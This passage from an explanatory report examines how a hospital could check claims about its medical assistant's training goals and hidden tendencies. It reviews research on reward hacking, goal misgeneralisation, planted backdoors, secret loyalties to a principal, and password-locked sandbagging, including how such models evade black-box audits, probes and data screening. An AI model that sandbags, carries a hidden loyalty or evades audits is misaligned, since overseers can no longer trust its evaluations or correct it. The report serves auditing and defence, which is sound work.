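Even a complete list of a model's training files would not settle claim C, that training did not reward the model for agreeing with users. A developer can use the same conversations to encourage agreement or to discourage it, depending on how it scores them. The hospital's monitoring record contains none of those scores.

People use the word "objective" for three different things, and different evidence bears on each.

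| Meaning of "objective" | Example for the hospital's assistant | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Written intention | "Correct a nurse who proposes a wrong dose" | Published behaviour specifications, instructions to raters |
| Reward signals | Raters' scores, which may be higher for agreeable answers | Reward definitions, graders' code, stored scores |
| Learned goal, if there is one | The assistant acts as if it were seeking approval | Behaviour where different goals lead to different actions, and the model's internals |

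*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term goal misspecification for a reward that fails to capture its designers' intention. Goal misgeneralisation means the model learned a goal that looked right during training but turns out wrong in use. The same model can have both problems.

Claim C is about the reward signals, but the hospital probably cares more about the learned goal, because it wants to know whether the assistant will go along with a nurse who is wrong.

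### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In the simplest version, the observer assumes that the agent always chooses the actions that earn the most total reward. Even then, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward fits any behaviour, since it makes no action better than another. Doubling every reward also leaves the best actions unchanged.

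A less obvious change has the same effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best choices stay the same if a developer replaces the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R is the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it. The potential Φ gives each state a number, which must be 0 for a final state but can be anything for other states. Developers use this change, called potential shaping, to guide an agent while it learns.

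The added terms don't change which choices are best, because they cancel. After discounting, the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained for entering it. Over a whole run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions don't affect that value.

Suppose a nurse proposes the right drug at the wrong dose. A very simple assistant has three states: "start", "agreed" (it has told the nurse that the drug is right) and "end". A correction earns more reward if the assistant agrees first, because nurses then accept it more readily. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for "agreed" and 0 for the other states.

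| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to end: correct the dose at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Start to agreed: agree about the drug | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Agreed to end: correct the dose | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Agreed to agreed: agree about the drug again | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under R, correcting the dose at once earns 5, while agreeing first and then correcting it earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under R′, the totals are again 5 and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Once the assistant has agreed, agreeing again before correcting the dose lowers its total from that point by 1 under either reward. The best behaviour under both rewards is therefore to agree once and then correct the dose.

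Yet R gives nothing for agreement, and R′ gives 9 for agreement and nothing for the correction that follows. Claim C would therefore be true of an assistant trained with R and false of one trained with R′. If both had learned perfectly, no one could tell them apart from their transcripts. Real training is imperfect, so the two assistants might make different mistakes, but the hospital could use those mistakes as evidence only if it knew which ones each reward tends to produce.

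Even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour can leave its rewards undetermined. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider an agent that usually picks good actions but has some chance of picking any action. With 100 states and 5 actions in each, there are 500 unknown rewards. The agent's behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

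How much ambiguity about the reward matters depends on what the observer wants to do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible given unlimited data of each kind. The remaining ambiguity is usually harmless for someone who only wants to reproduce the best behaviour in the same environment, but it can be serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so both produce the same behaviour. If the action nearly always leads to B in another environment, the two rewards may call for different choices there. The paper proves that when the odds of the outcomes change, a reward inferred from the old environment can be almost arbitrarily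 wrong in the new one.

Their results also suggest asking a developer for its raters' stored comparisons, in which a person judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Such comparisons can reveal much more about the reward than a trained agent's behaviour can. If the person errs more often when the two are close in value, the frequency of errors shows how much better one is than the other. Under ideal conditions, such comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. The stored comparisons are therefore likely to give the hospital more information about claim C than its own transcripts can.

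### An agent that is bad at getting what it wants

The argument so far assumes that the agent is good at earning reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption because it examines whether a machine could infer what people want, and people are not fully rational.

They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. Write p(R) for the behaviour that results. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then

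(−p)(−R) = p(R)

because the two minus signs cancel. If p is rational, −p is anti-rational: it reliably picks the worst action by its own standard. An assistant that corrects wrong doses may value correct doses and pursue them well, or it may value wrong doses and fail at every attempt to bring them about. The two assistants would act identically in every situation, so putting them in new environments would not help.

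Complexity is little reason to reject the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a program describing the rational agent needs only two extra minus signs to describe the anti-rational one. An agent with no goals, only a fixed set of habits, may be simpler to describe than either. They conclude that an observer must add assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which the observations cannot supply.

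For an AI model, knowledge of the training process can replace many of these assumptions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the score, so it would be very strange for it to produce a model that systematically lowered its score. This is process evidence against the anti-rational explanation.

### What can be learned from more environments

If the agent is known to be competent, observing it under different conditions narrows down which rewards it could be pursuing. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, such as the choice of units, always remains. Experimental ambiguity arises when the agent's choices in one environment fit several different rewards, and an experimenter who can design environments freely can remove it with a fairly small number of them. A constant reward, which values every outcome equally, still fits any behavior,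 so the experimenter has to assume that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

Cao and colleagues proved that two discount rates, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. In the three-state example, if γ falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and the rewards R and R′ in the table stay the same, agreeing first earns only 0.4 × 10 = 4 with R, so the assistant does better to correct the dose at once for 5. With R′, agreeing first still earns 9. Observing the less patient assistant once would therefore show which reward it had.

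Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state, and Cao and colleagues assume that it depends only on the state and the action. Their results depend on these assumptions, because if the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping preserves the best choices in every environment with the same discount rate. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether a set of environments is varied enough. They also prove that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent's actions and of everything else, such as the weather. This ambiguity can be harmless, since a bonus on rainy days would not change what the agent does.

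The hospital can vary the questions it asks, but it cannot change the discount rate used in training, and its assistant does not maximise any reward exactly. A more basic difficulty is that these methods look for a reward that explains what the agent does now. If the assistant learned something other than what its developer rewarded, even a perfect method would find the learned goal and would not settle claim C.

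### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A developer can examine the reward signals directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company doing this after its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

People first noticed the habit in ordinary use. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for "goblin" to be included in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

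Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and production data showed that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)).

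That figure does not identify the cause. The standing instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The model might talk about goblins because of those instructions, even if training had never favoured the word, or because training had rewarded it. Either explanation would produce a cluster under Nerdy, so the cluster does little to distinguish between them.

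OpenAI found the likely cause in its training records. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because creature words might have been more common in tasks with generally higher scores.

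The audit is much better evidence about the reward than the production data is, but it is incomplete. The 76.2 per cent figure is a share of datasets and does not measure the size of the advantage. The most direct test of the cause would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether the goblins disappeared, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

OpenAI also had to explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy instructions, since it had applied the reward only with them. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions, which suggests that the habit carried over from one condition to the other. Later training could then reinforce the habit, because OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once goblins had become common in the outputs, they could enter the fine-tuning data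 and make the next model more likely to mention them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". If the instruction worked, a monitoring record from Codex would show fewer mentions of goblins, although the model's training had not changed.

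Through monitoring, OpenAI found the habit, measured its growth and identified Nerdy as the personality whose reward deserved a closer look. Monitoring could not have shown that a reward favoured goblins, or that the mentions outside Nerdy had the same origin. A customer with only its own transcripts would have learned less than OpenAI did, because it could not have compared usage across all of ChatGPT.

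Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to monitor, because a program can count a rare word. To count cases of undue agreement, someone has to judge whether the user was right.

### When a correct reward teaches the wrong goal

Even if a developer hands over every reward definition and every score, and all of them match the written intention, the model may have learned to pursue something else.

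Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles.

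Every reward in that training run was correct, but getting the coin and going to the right had always earned the same score, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the new levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a language model without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

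Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, even if the model does not represent that goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is about goals that a model does represent internally, whether explicitly or in some less obvious form. An assessor should say which meaning a claim uses, because behaviour can support a claim about the task a model performs, but a claim about an internal representation also needs evidence from the model's internals.

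The same thing can happen when developers train a language model with reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every multiple-choice question in a biased training set was option A. The reward for choosing A was correct each time, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

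A record of rewards can also mislead if it covers only the last stage of training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a small model to act as either of two characters, Alice and Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused questions labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero because training had made the model act as Alice almost every time.

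An auditor who saw only the reinforcement learning records would find a sensible reward and improving scores. The problem would be visible in the fine-tuning data. Barzdukas and colleagues planted this weakness deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like it, so their experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how far a full training history helps to predict the goal an agent learns. They trained agents in simple mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then trained many of them again on a different object. They tested each agent by offering it a choice between two objects, in 276 combinations. After the second stage of training, agents kept a preference for the features of their first goal, even when the second goal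 had none of those features.

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. It predicted them better than a version that considered only the last stage, and it worked for agents trained in two stages even though they had fitted it only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so in these mazes, the goals an agent had been trained on mattered more than their order. The predictions were imperfect, and the agents were tiny compared with a language model. Still, the work indicates that to infer a learned goal from a reward record, a developer would need the complete history and a tested account of how training history affects a model's behavior in new situations.

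### What the hospital should ask about claim C

The hospital could ask the developer to check whether its rewards favored agreeing with the user, as OpenAI audited its own rewards for goblins. The audit should use training questions on which the user was wrong, and compare the scores of answers that agreed with the user against those of answers that corrected the mistake. Questions on which the user was right help little, because an accurate answer agrees with the user anyway.

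Suppose the developer compares 1,000 such pairs, and the agreeing answer scores higher in 40 of them. The reward usually favoured correction, but in those 40 cases it favoured agreement with a mistaken user, so claim C as worded is false. The hospital would do better to claim that the reward favoured agreement with mistaken users in no more than a stated share of cases, for each reward signal and each kind of question. The audit should also cover any earlier model whose outputs the developer used for fine-tuning. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that it never rewarded this model for agreement, even though the model had learned to agree with mistaken users from another model's answers.

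The monitoring record can also provide some evidence. Suppose pharmacists find 200 stored conversations in which a nurse made a harmless mistake, and the assistant went along with the mistake in 30 of them. Suppose a result like this has a probability of 0.6 if training rewarded agreement and 0.3 if it did not, since a model might also pick up agreeableness from the human writing it was trained on. The likelihood ratio for claim C is then 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A hospital that had given the claim a probability of one half would now give it one third. The developer's audit could move that figure much further in either direction.

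Even if the audit supports claim C, the assistant may defer to nurses who are wrong. Rewards can separate accuracy from agreement only where the two differ, as with the coin and the right-hand end of the level. The hospital should therefore ask how many training conversations involved a mistaken user. The 2 per cent that made such a difference in CoinRun doesn't show how many a language model needs.

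Conversely, the assistant may correct nurses reliably even if training once rewarded agreement, because later training may have outweighed that reward. To find out how it treats mistaken nurses now, the hospital has to count only the conversations in which the nurse was mistaken. If the assistant corrected the nurse in every one of 200 such conversations, the upper limit on its rate of going along with these mistakes would still be about 1.5 per cent.

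## Looking for behaviour that ordinary use does not trigger

The hospital's first three claims are about what its assistant does in ordinary use or what its developer did in training. Claim D, that the model has no concealed tendency to favour one drug supplier, also covers conversations that have never taken place.

### Claims about what a model would do

A latent disposition is a tendency to behave a certain way if a trigger arises, and a model can have one even if the trigger never does. In the same way, a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and ten years in a cupboard do not show that it is unbreakable.

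*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example in Gaperon-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. During pretraining, the model learned to switch from English to French when it reads a certain nine-token Latin phrase. Users are very unlikely to type that phrase by chance, so someone could monitor the model's English conversations for years without seeing the switch.

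A backdoor is a trigger and response that someone has planted in a model. The trigger can be a phrase, a situation, or several conditions at once. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding assistant that adds security flaws only when it recognises American software and also finds a particular company's name. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses models that need no external trigger and use their own judgement about when to help the person or organisation they favour, so searching for a suspicious phrase would not expose them.

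### When a longer record helps

A disposition causes an alert only if the trigger occurs, the model responds to it and the monitor recognises the response. The expected number of alerts is therefore

expected alerts = n × q × r × s

where n is the number of conversations, q is the share that contain the trigger, r is how often the model responds to it, and s is the monitor's sensitivity to that response.

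Suppose the trigger is a mention of a particular tender, which comes up in 10 of the hospital's 3 million conversations. A biased assistant favours the supplier in 70 per cent of those 10, and the monitor detects 5 per cent of the cases of favouritism. The expected number of alerts is 0.35, so the biased assistant has about a 70 per cent chance of leaving a clean record. If there are no false alarms, an impartial assistant always leaves a clean record, so such a record gives a likelihood ratio for claim D of only 1/0.70, or 1.4. A clean record ten times as long, with 100 mentions of the tender, would raise the ratio to about 35. But if q or s is zero, the ratio is 1 however long the record is, as in the earlier calculation for a trigger that never occurs.

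For claim D, s may well be close to zero, because the hospital's monitor looks for dangerous advice, and recommending the right dose of a favoured company's drug is not dangerous. The hospital could partly fix this by having pharmacists or a second model reread the stored conversations in which several companies sold a suitable drug, and count how often the assistant recommended each company's drug. This would raise s, but it would not reveal behaviour whose trigger never appeared in those conversations.

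Conditions for monitoring are good when ordinary use often triggers a behaviour and the logs record it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People often ask such questions, and if a model looks up someone's views with a search tool, a record of its tool calls will include the search.

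Rarer triggers are much harder to find by chance. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers used a model deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. They let it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. That text would not have set off the behaviour, because it was about Harry Potter but not obsessive.

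### A secret loyalty planted for testing

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built planted test models with a disposition similar to the one in claim D. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. Here the principal was a politician, and the model was supposed to encourage a user to take harmful action if the user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. Otherwise it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

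Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. In 200 new conversations that met the conditions, the models showed the behaviour 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user was not extreme, and in at most 1 per cent of those where an extreme user supported a different politician. A language model labelled the conversations, and its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases. All five errors were false alarms, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

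On ordinary input, the models hardly differed from the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the next token:

D = sum over all tokens of P × ln(P/Q)

Here P is the probability that the original model gives a token, and Q is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero. Averaged over real chat conversations, D was 0.0019, 0.0043 and 0.0040 nats per token for the three sizes. (A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.)

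An auditor who has the original model can detect even such a small difference. D is the average amount by which each token from the original model raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in that model's favour. At 0.004 nats per token, 2,500 tokens (a few pages of text) raise the logarithm by 10 on average, which corresponds to a ratio of about 22,000. An auditor with both sets of weights could compare the files directly.

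But this comparison shows only that someone changed the model. Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, and D does not show what either change does when a trigger is present. Because D is an average, a large but rare difference can also have little effect on it. If the two models differed by 10 nats per token in only one in a million conversations of similar length, this would add 0.00001 nats per token to the average.

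The hospital has only the finished assistant, so it can't calculate D, which requires the original model. Nothing in ordinary conversations would look unusual.

### How much an auditor needs to know

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether an auditor who could only query the models would find the loyalty. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the beginning of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, they wrote 10 prompts and ran each one three times, for a total of 30 attempts. They repeated this for five levels of knowledge. The table combines the results from all five techniques.

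| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| The principal, but not the condition | 7 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
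| Both the principal and the condition | 7 of 150 | 20 of 150 | 25 of 150 |

Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the condition. But even an auditor who knew both usually failed on any single attempt.

The zeros don't prove that the techniques can never work. One technique succeeded in 0 of 30 attempts on one model, but by the rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. At that rate, an auditor who made 300 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 30 attempts used only 10 different prompts. If each prompt always gave the same result, there would be only 10 independent attempts, and the upper limit would be about 26 per cent. For all five techniques together, 0 of 150 gives an upper limit of about 2 per cent if the attempts were independent.

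An auditor also has to tell real admissions from invented ones, because a leading question can prompt a model to claim a secret loyalty it does not have. An automated judge flagged 106 answers across all the models, and Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 when they checked by hand.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model. It did not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals until they gave it both the principal and the condition. With that information, it found the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of 20 conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its conversations, because it often went along with extreme requests whoever they favoured.

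A fair test therefore needs a comparison. When Lamerton and Roger used the five techniques with full knowledge on the 7-billion-weight model, they detected loyalty to the real principal in 18 per cent of 50 attempts, and to four substitute politicians in 4 to 8 per cent. The hospital's plan to swap suppliers' names makes the same comparison. An assistant that praises every company's drug when the question invites praise has a fault, but it isn't favouring one supplier.

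### Screening the training data

The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on the planted conversations mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Planted share of the data | How often the model showed the loyalty under the trigger | Planted conversations among those rated 5 |
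|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution barely weakened the loyalty, but the models were trained on about the same number of planted conversations in each case. The experiment therefore tests how well screening works when planted examples are rarer, but it doesn't show how few examples are enough to plant a loyalty.

A person who read only the highest-rated conversations would have found a planted one in every mixture. An earlier post on the same work, *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, argues that one such example should be enough to start a full investigation, because there is no innocent reason for training data to show an assistant giving practical guidance for political violence.

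Screening would be harder if planted conversations made up a much smaller share of the data. Two ordinary conversations in each mixture received the top rating, a false alarm rate of roughly 2 per cent. At that rate, a screen that caught 40 of 100 planted conversations in a dataset of a million would also flag about 20,000 ordinary ones, so a reviewer would have to read around 500 flagged conversations to find each planted one.

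The content matters even more in the hospital example, because a conversation in which an assistant recommends a suitable drug from a particular company looks normal, while one that encourages violence stands out. A developer could still look for a pattern across many conversations, for example by counting how often the training answers recommend each company when several sell the same drug. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could craft data to evade screening entirely, citing the research on subliminal learning described earlier.

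### The sandbagging game

Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted, but in an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour and another has to find it without being told which models have it. In December 2025, AISI published the results of such a game in a study with researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI. The hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which could make a dangerous model look harmless in a test of its abilities.

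*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team that prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a feature that served as a password. The other three were benign, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors, or blue team, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

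| Model | True behaviour | Verdict in phase one | Verdict in phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | Benign (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking tasks | Sandbagging (right) | Benign (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign | Sandbagging (wrong) | Benign (right) |
| Yew | Benign | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

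The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar, because its wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. It also led the team to suspect benign models. An automated reader flagged Baobab as suspicious for scoring almost exactly 50 per cent on a science test. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already knew to be benign, with extra layers that did nothing. These layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected better results and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

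Probes worked better. Those trained to recognise deception gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had given Baobab and Oak, such as using too many double negatives, so the blue team didn't rely on the probes.

The most useful method was brief training on a single correct answer to a test question. One example may be enough to bring out a hidden ability. It restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tasks where they had underperformed. The method exposed Cedar during the game, but the team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. It could also raise false alarms, because some benign models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science test.

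Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. A developer that only wants to know what a model can do could briefly train every model before testing it, whether or not it seems to be sandbagging. This would be less useful for claim D. Training Oak on other kinds of task hardly improved its hacking performance. To remove a narrow bias towards a supplier, the hospital might therefore have to train on examples that include the trigger, which it does not know.

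The game was too small to measure how accurate these methods are. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or fewer right 19 per cent of the time, and two or fewer right half the time. Taylor and colleagues say the study provides no quantitative guarantees. They also ran an easier trial game with simpler models, in which the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

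### Searching for the trigger itself

Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger instead of waiting for it to occur. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the same calculation as before, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

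Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger phrase from the weights alone, without running the model. This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of the 16 whose attacker had adapted to the method. A clean scan is therefore better evidence that a model has no ordinary backdoor than that it has none designed to evade the scan. Both methods require access to the weights, which the hospital does not have.

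### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Any such search also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, for example to decide on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any loan application by altering a few details.

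Their first theorem concerns an auditor who can only query the model. If one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

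The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In effect, the trigger is a valid signature, so finding a trigger would be as hard as forging a signature. An auditor who inspects the weights might notice the mechanism that checks signatures but could not activate it.

The second theorem concerns an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It covers only a simple kind of model, in which one layer has random weights and only the next layer is trained. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that some newer cryptography also relies on. If the assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can tell a model with the backdoor from a clean one.

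Every efficient test would give almost the same results for both models, so the likelihood ratio for its result would be very close to 1. The trainer can also follow the correct procedure on the correct data and tamper only with the random numbers. This exposes a gap in the checks on training logs described earlier. A developer that publishes a fingerprint of its random seed before training cannot change the seed afterwards, but it could have prepared a bad one from the start. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or help generate them.

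These theorems show that undetectable backdoors are possible in principle, not that anyone has put one in a commercial language model. The second theorem does not cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction behind it a proof of concept. Both theorems assume a trainer who deliberately cheats.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that an attacker who plants a trigger only by adding examples to the training data cannot use a rule that is too hard for a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples to learn. Some of the attacker's examples are labelled as triggers and some are not, and the model can respond correctly to new triggers only if it has learned the rule from these examples. The defender could then repeat the training and learn the rule too.

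Kaneko confirmed this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. For a learnable rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. For a rule chosen to be hard to learn, neither did better than chance. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection another way, such as by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

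The defender would struggle to get the labelled examples, because somebody must already have found inputs that set off the behaviour, and the hospital has not. Kaneko's result would become useful after a first incident, when investigators with access to the weights could use the known triggers to work out the rest of the rule.

### Are planted test models a fair comparison?

Most of this evidence comes from models deliberately trained to hide something, and behaviour that arises by accident may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about when or how to do so. A model that developed the tendency by itself might have to work this out in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. The blue team's poor results may therefore understate how detectable accidental sandbagging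 is.

Taylor and colleagues warn that brief training may work less well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, because such a model might resist the training. They also suggest that their own models may lack a clear concept of themselves as underperforming, which could make them harder to expose with probes or questions than a model that has one.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes a similar comparison between loyalties that an attacker plants and loyalties that arise by accident. An attacker can find out how auditors work and revise the model until it passes, whereas an ordinary training process does not aim to defeat audits. But an attacker has to get into the developer's systems and may leave traces in logs, data or weights, while an accidental loyalty involves no break-in to detect. Fear of punishment can also deter attackers,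 and they would plausibly choose from only a limited number of principals.

Process evidence is therefore especially useful against deliberate tampering, while behavioural tests probably work better against accidental bias. An assistant could come to favour one drug supplier because its training data contained a lot of that company's marketing. Nobody would have tried to hide this bias, so it might well show up in answers to ordinary questions about the company's drugs.

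Lamerton and Roger's models may also be easier to detect than a serious attacker's. The models showed the loyalty less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations, and Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better training data could close this gap. But they tested only methods that query a model, and they expect that examining a model's internals may work better.

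### What the hospital can establish about claim D

Unlike most auditors, the hospital can list the likely principals. If it buys from 20 suppliers, it can test for each one by asking the same medical question with different companies' names. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the principal raised the number of detections from none to a few.

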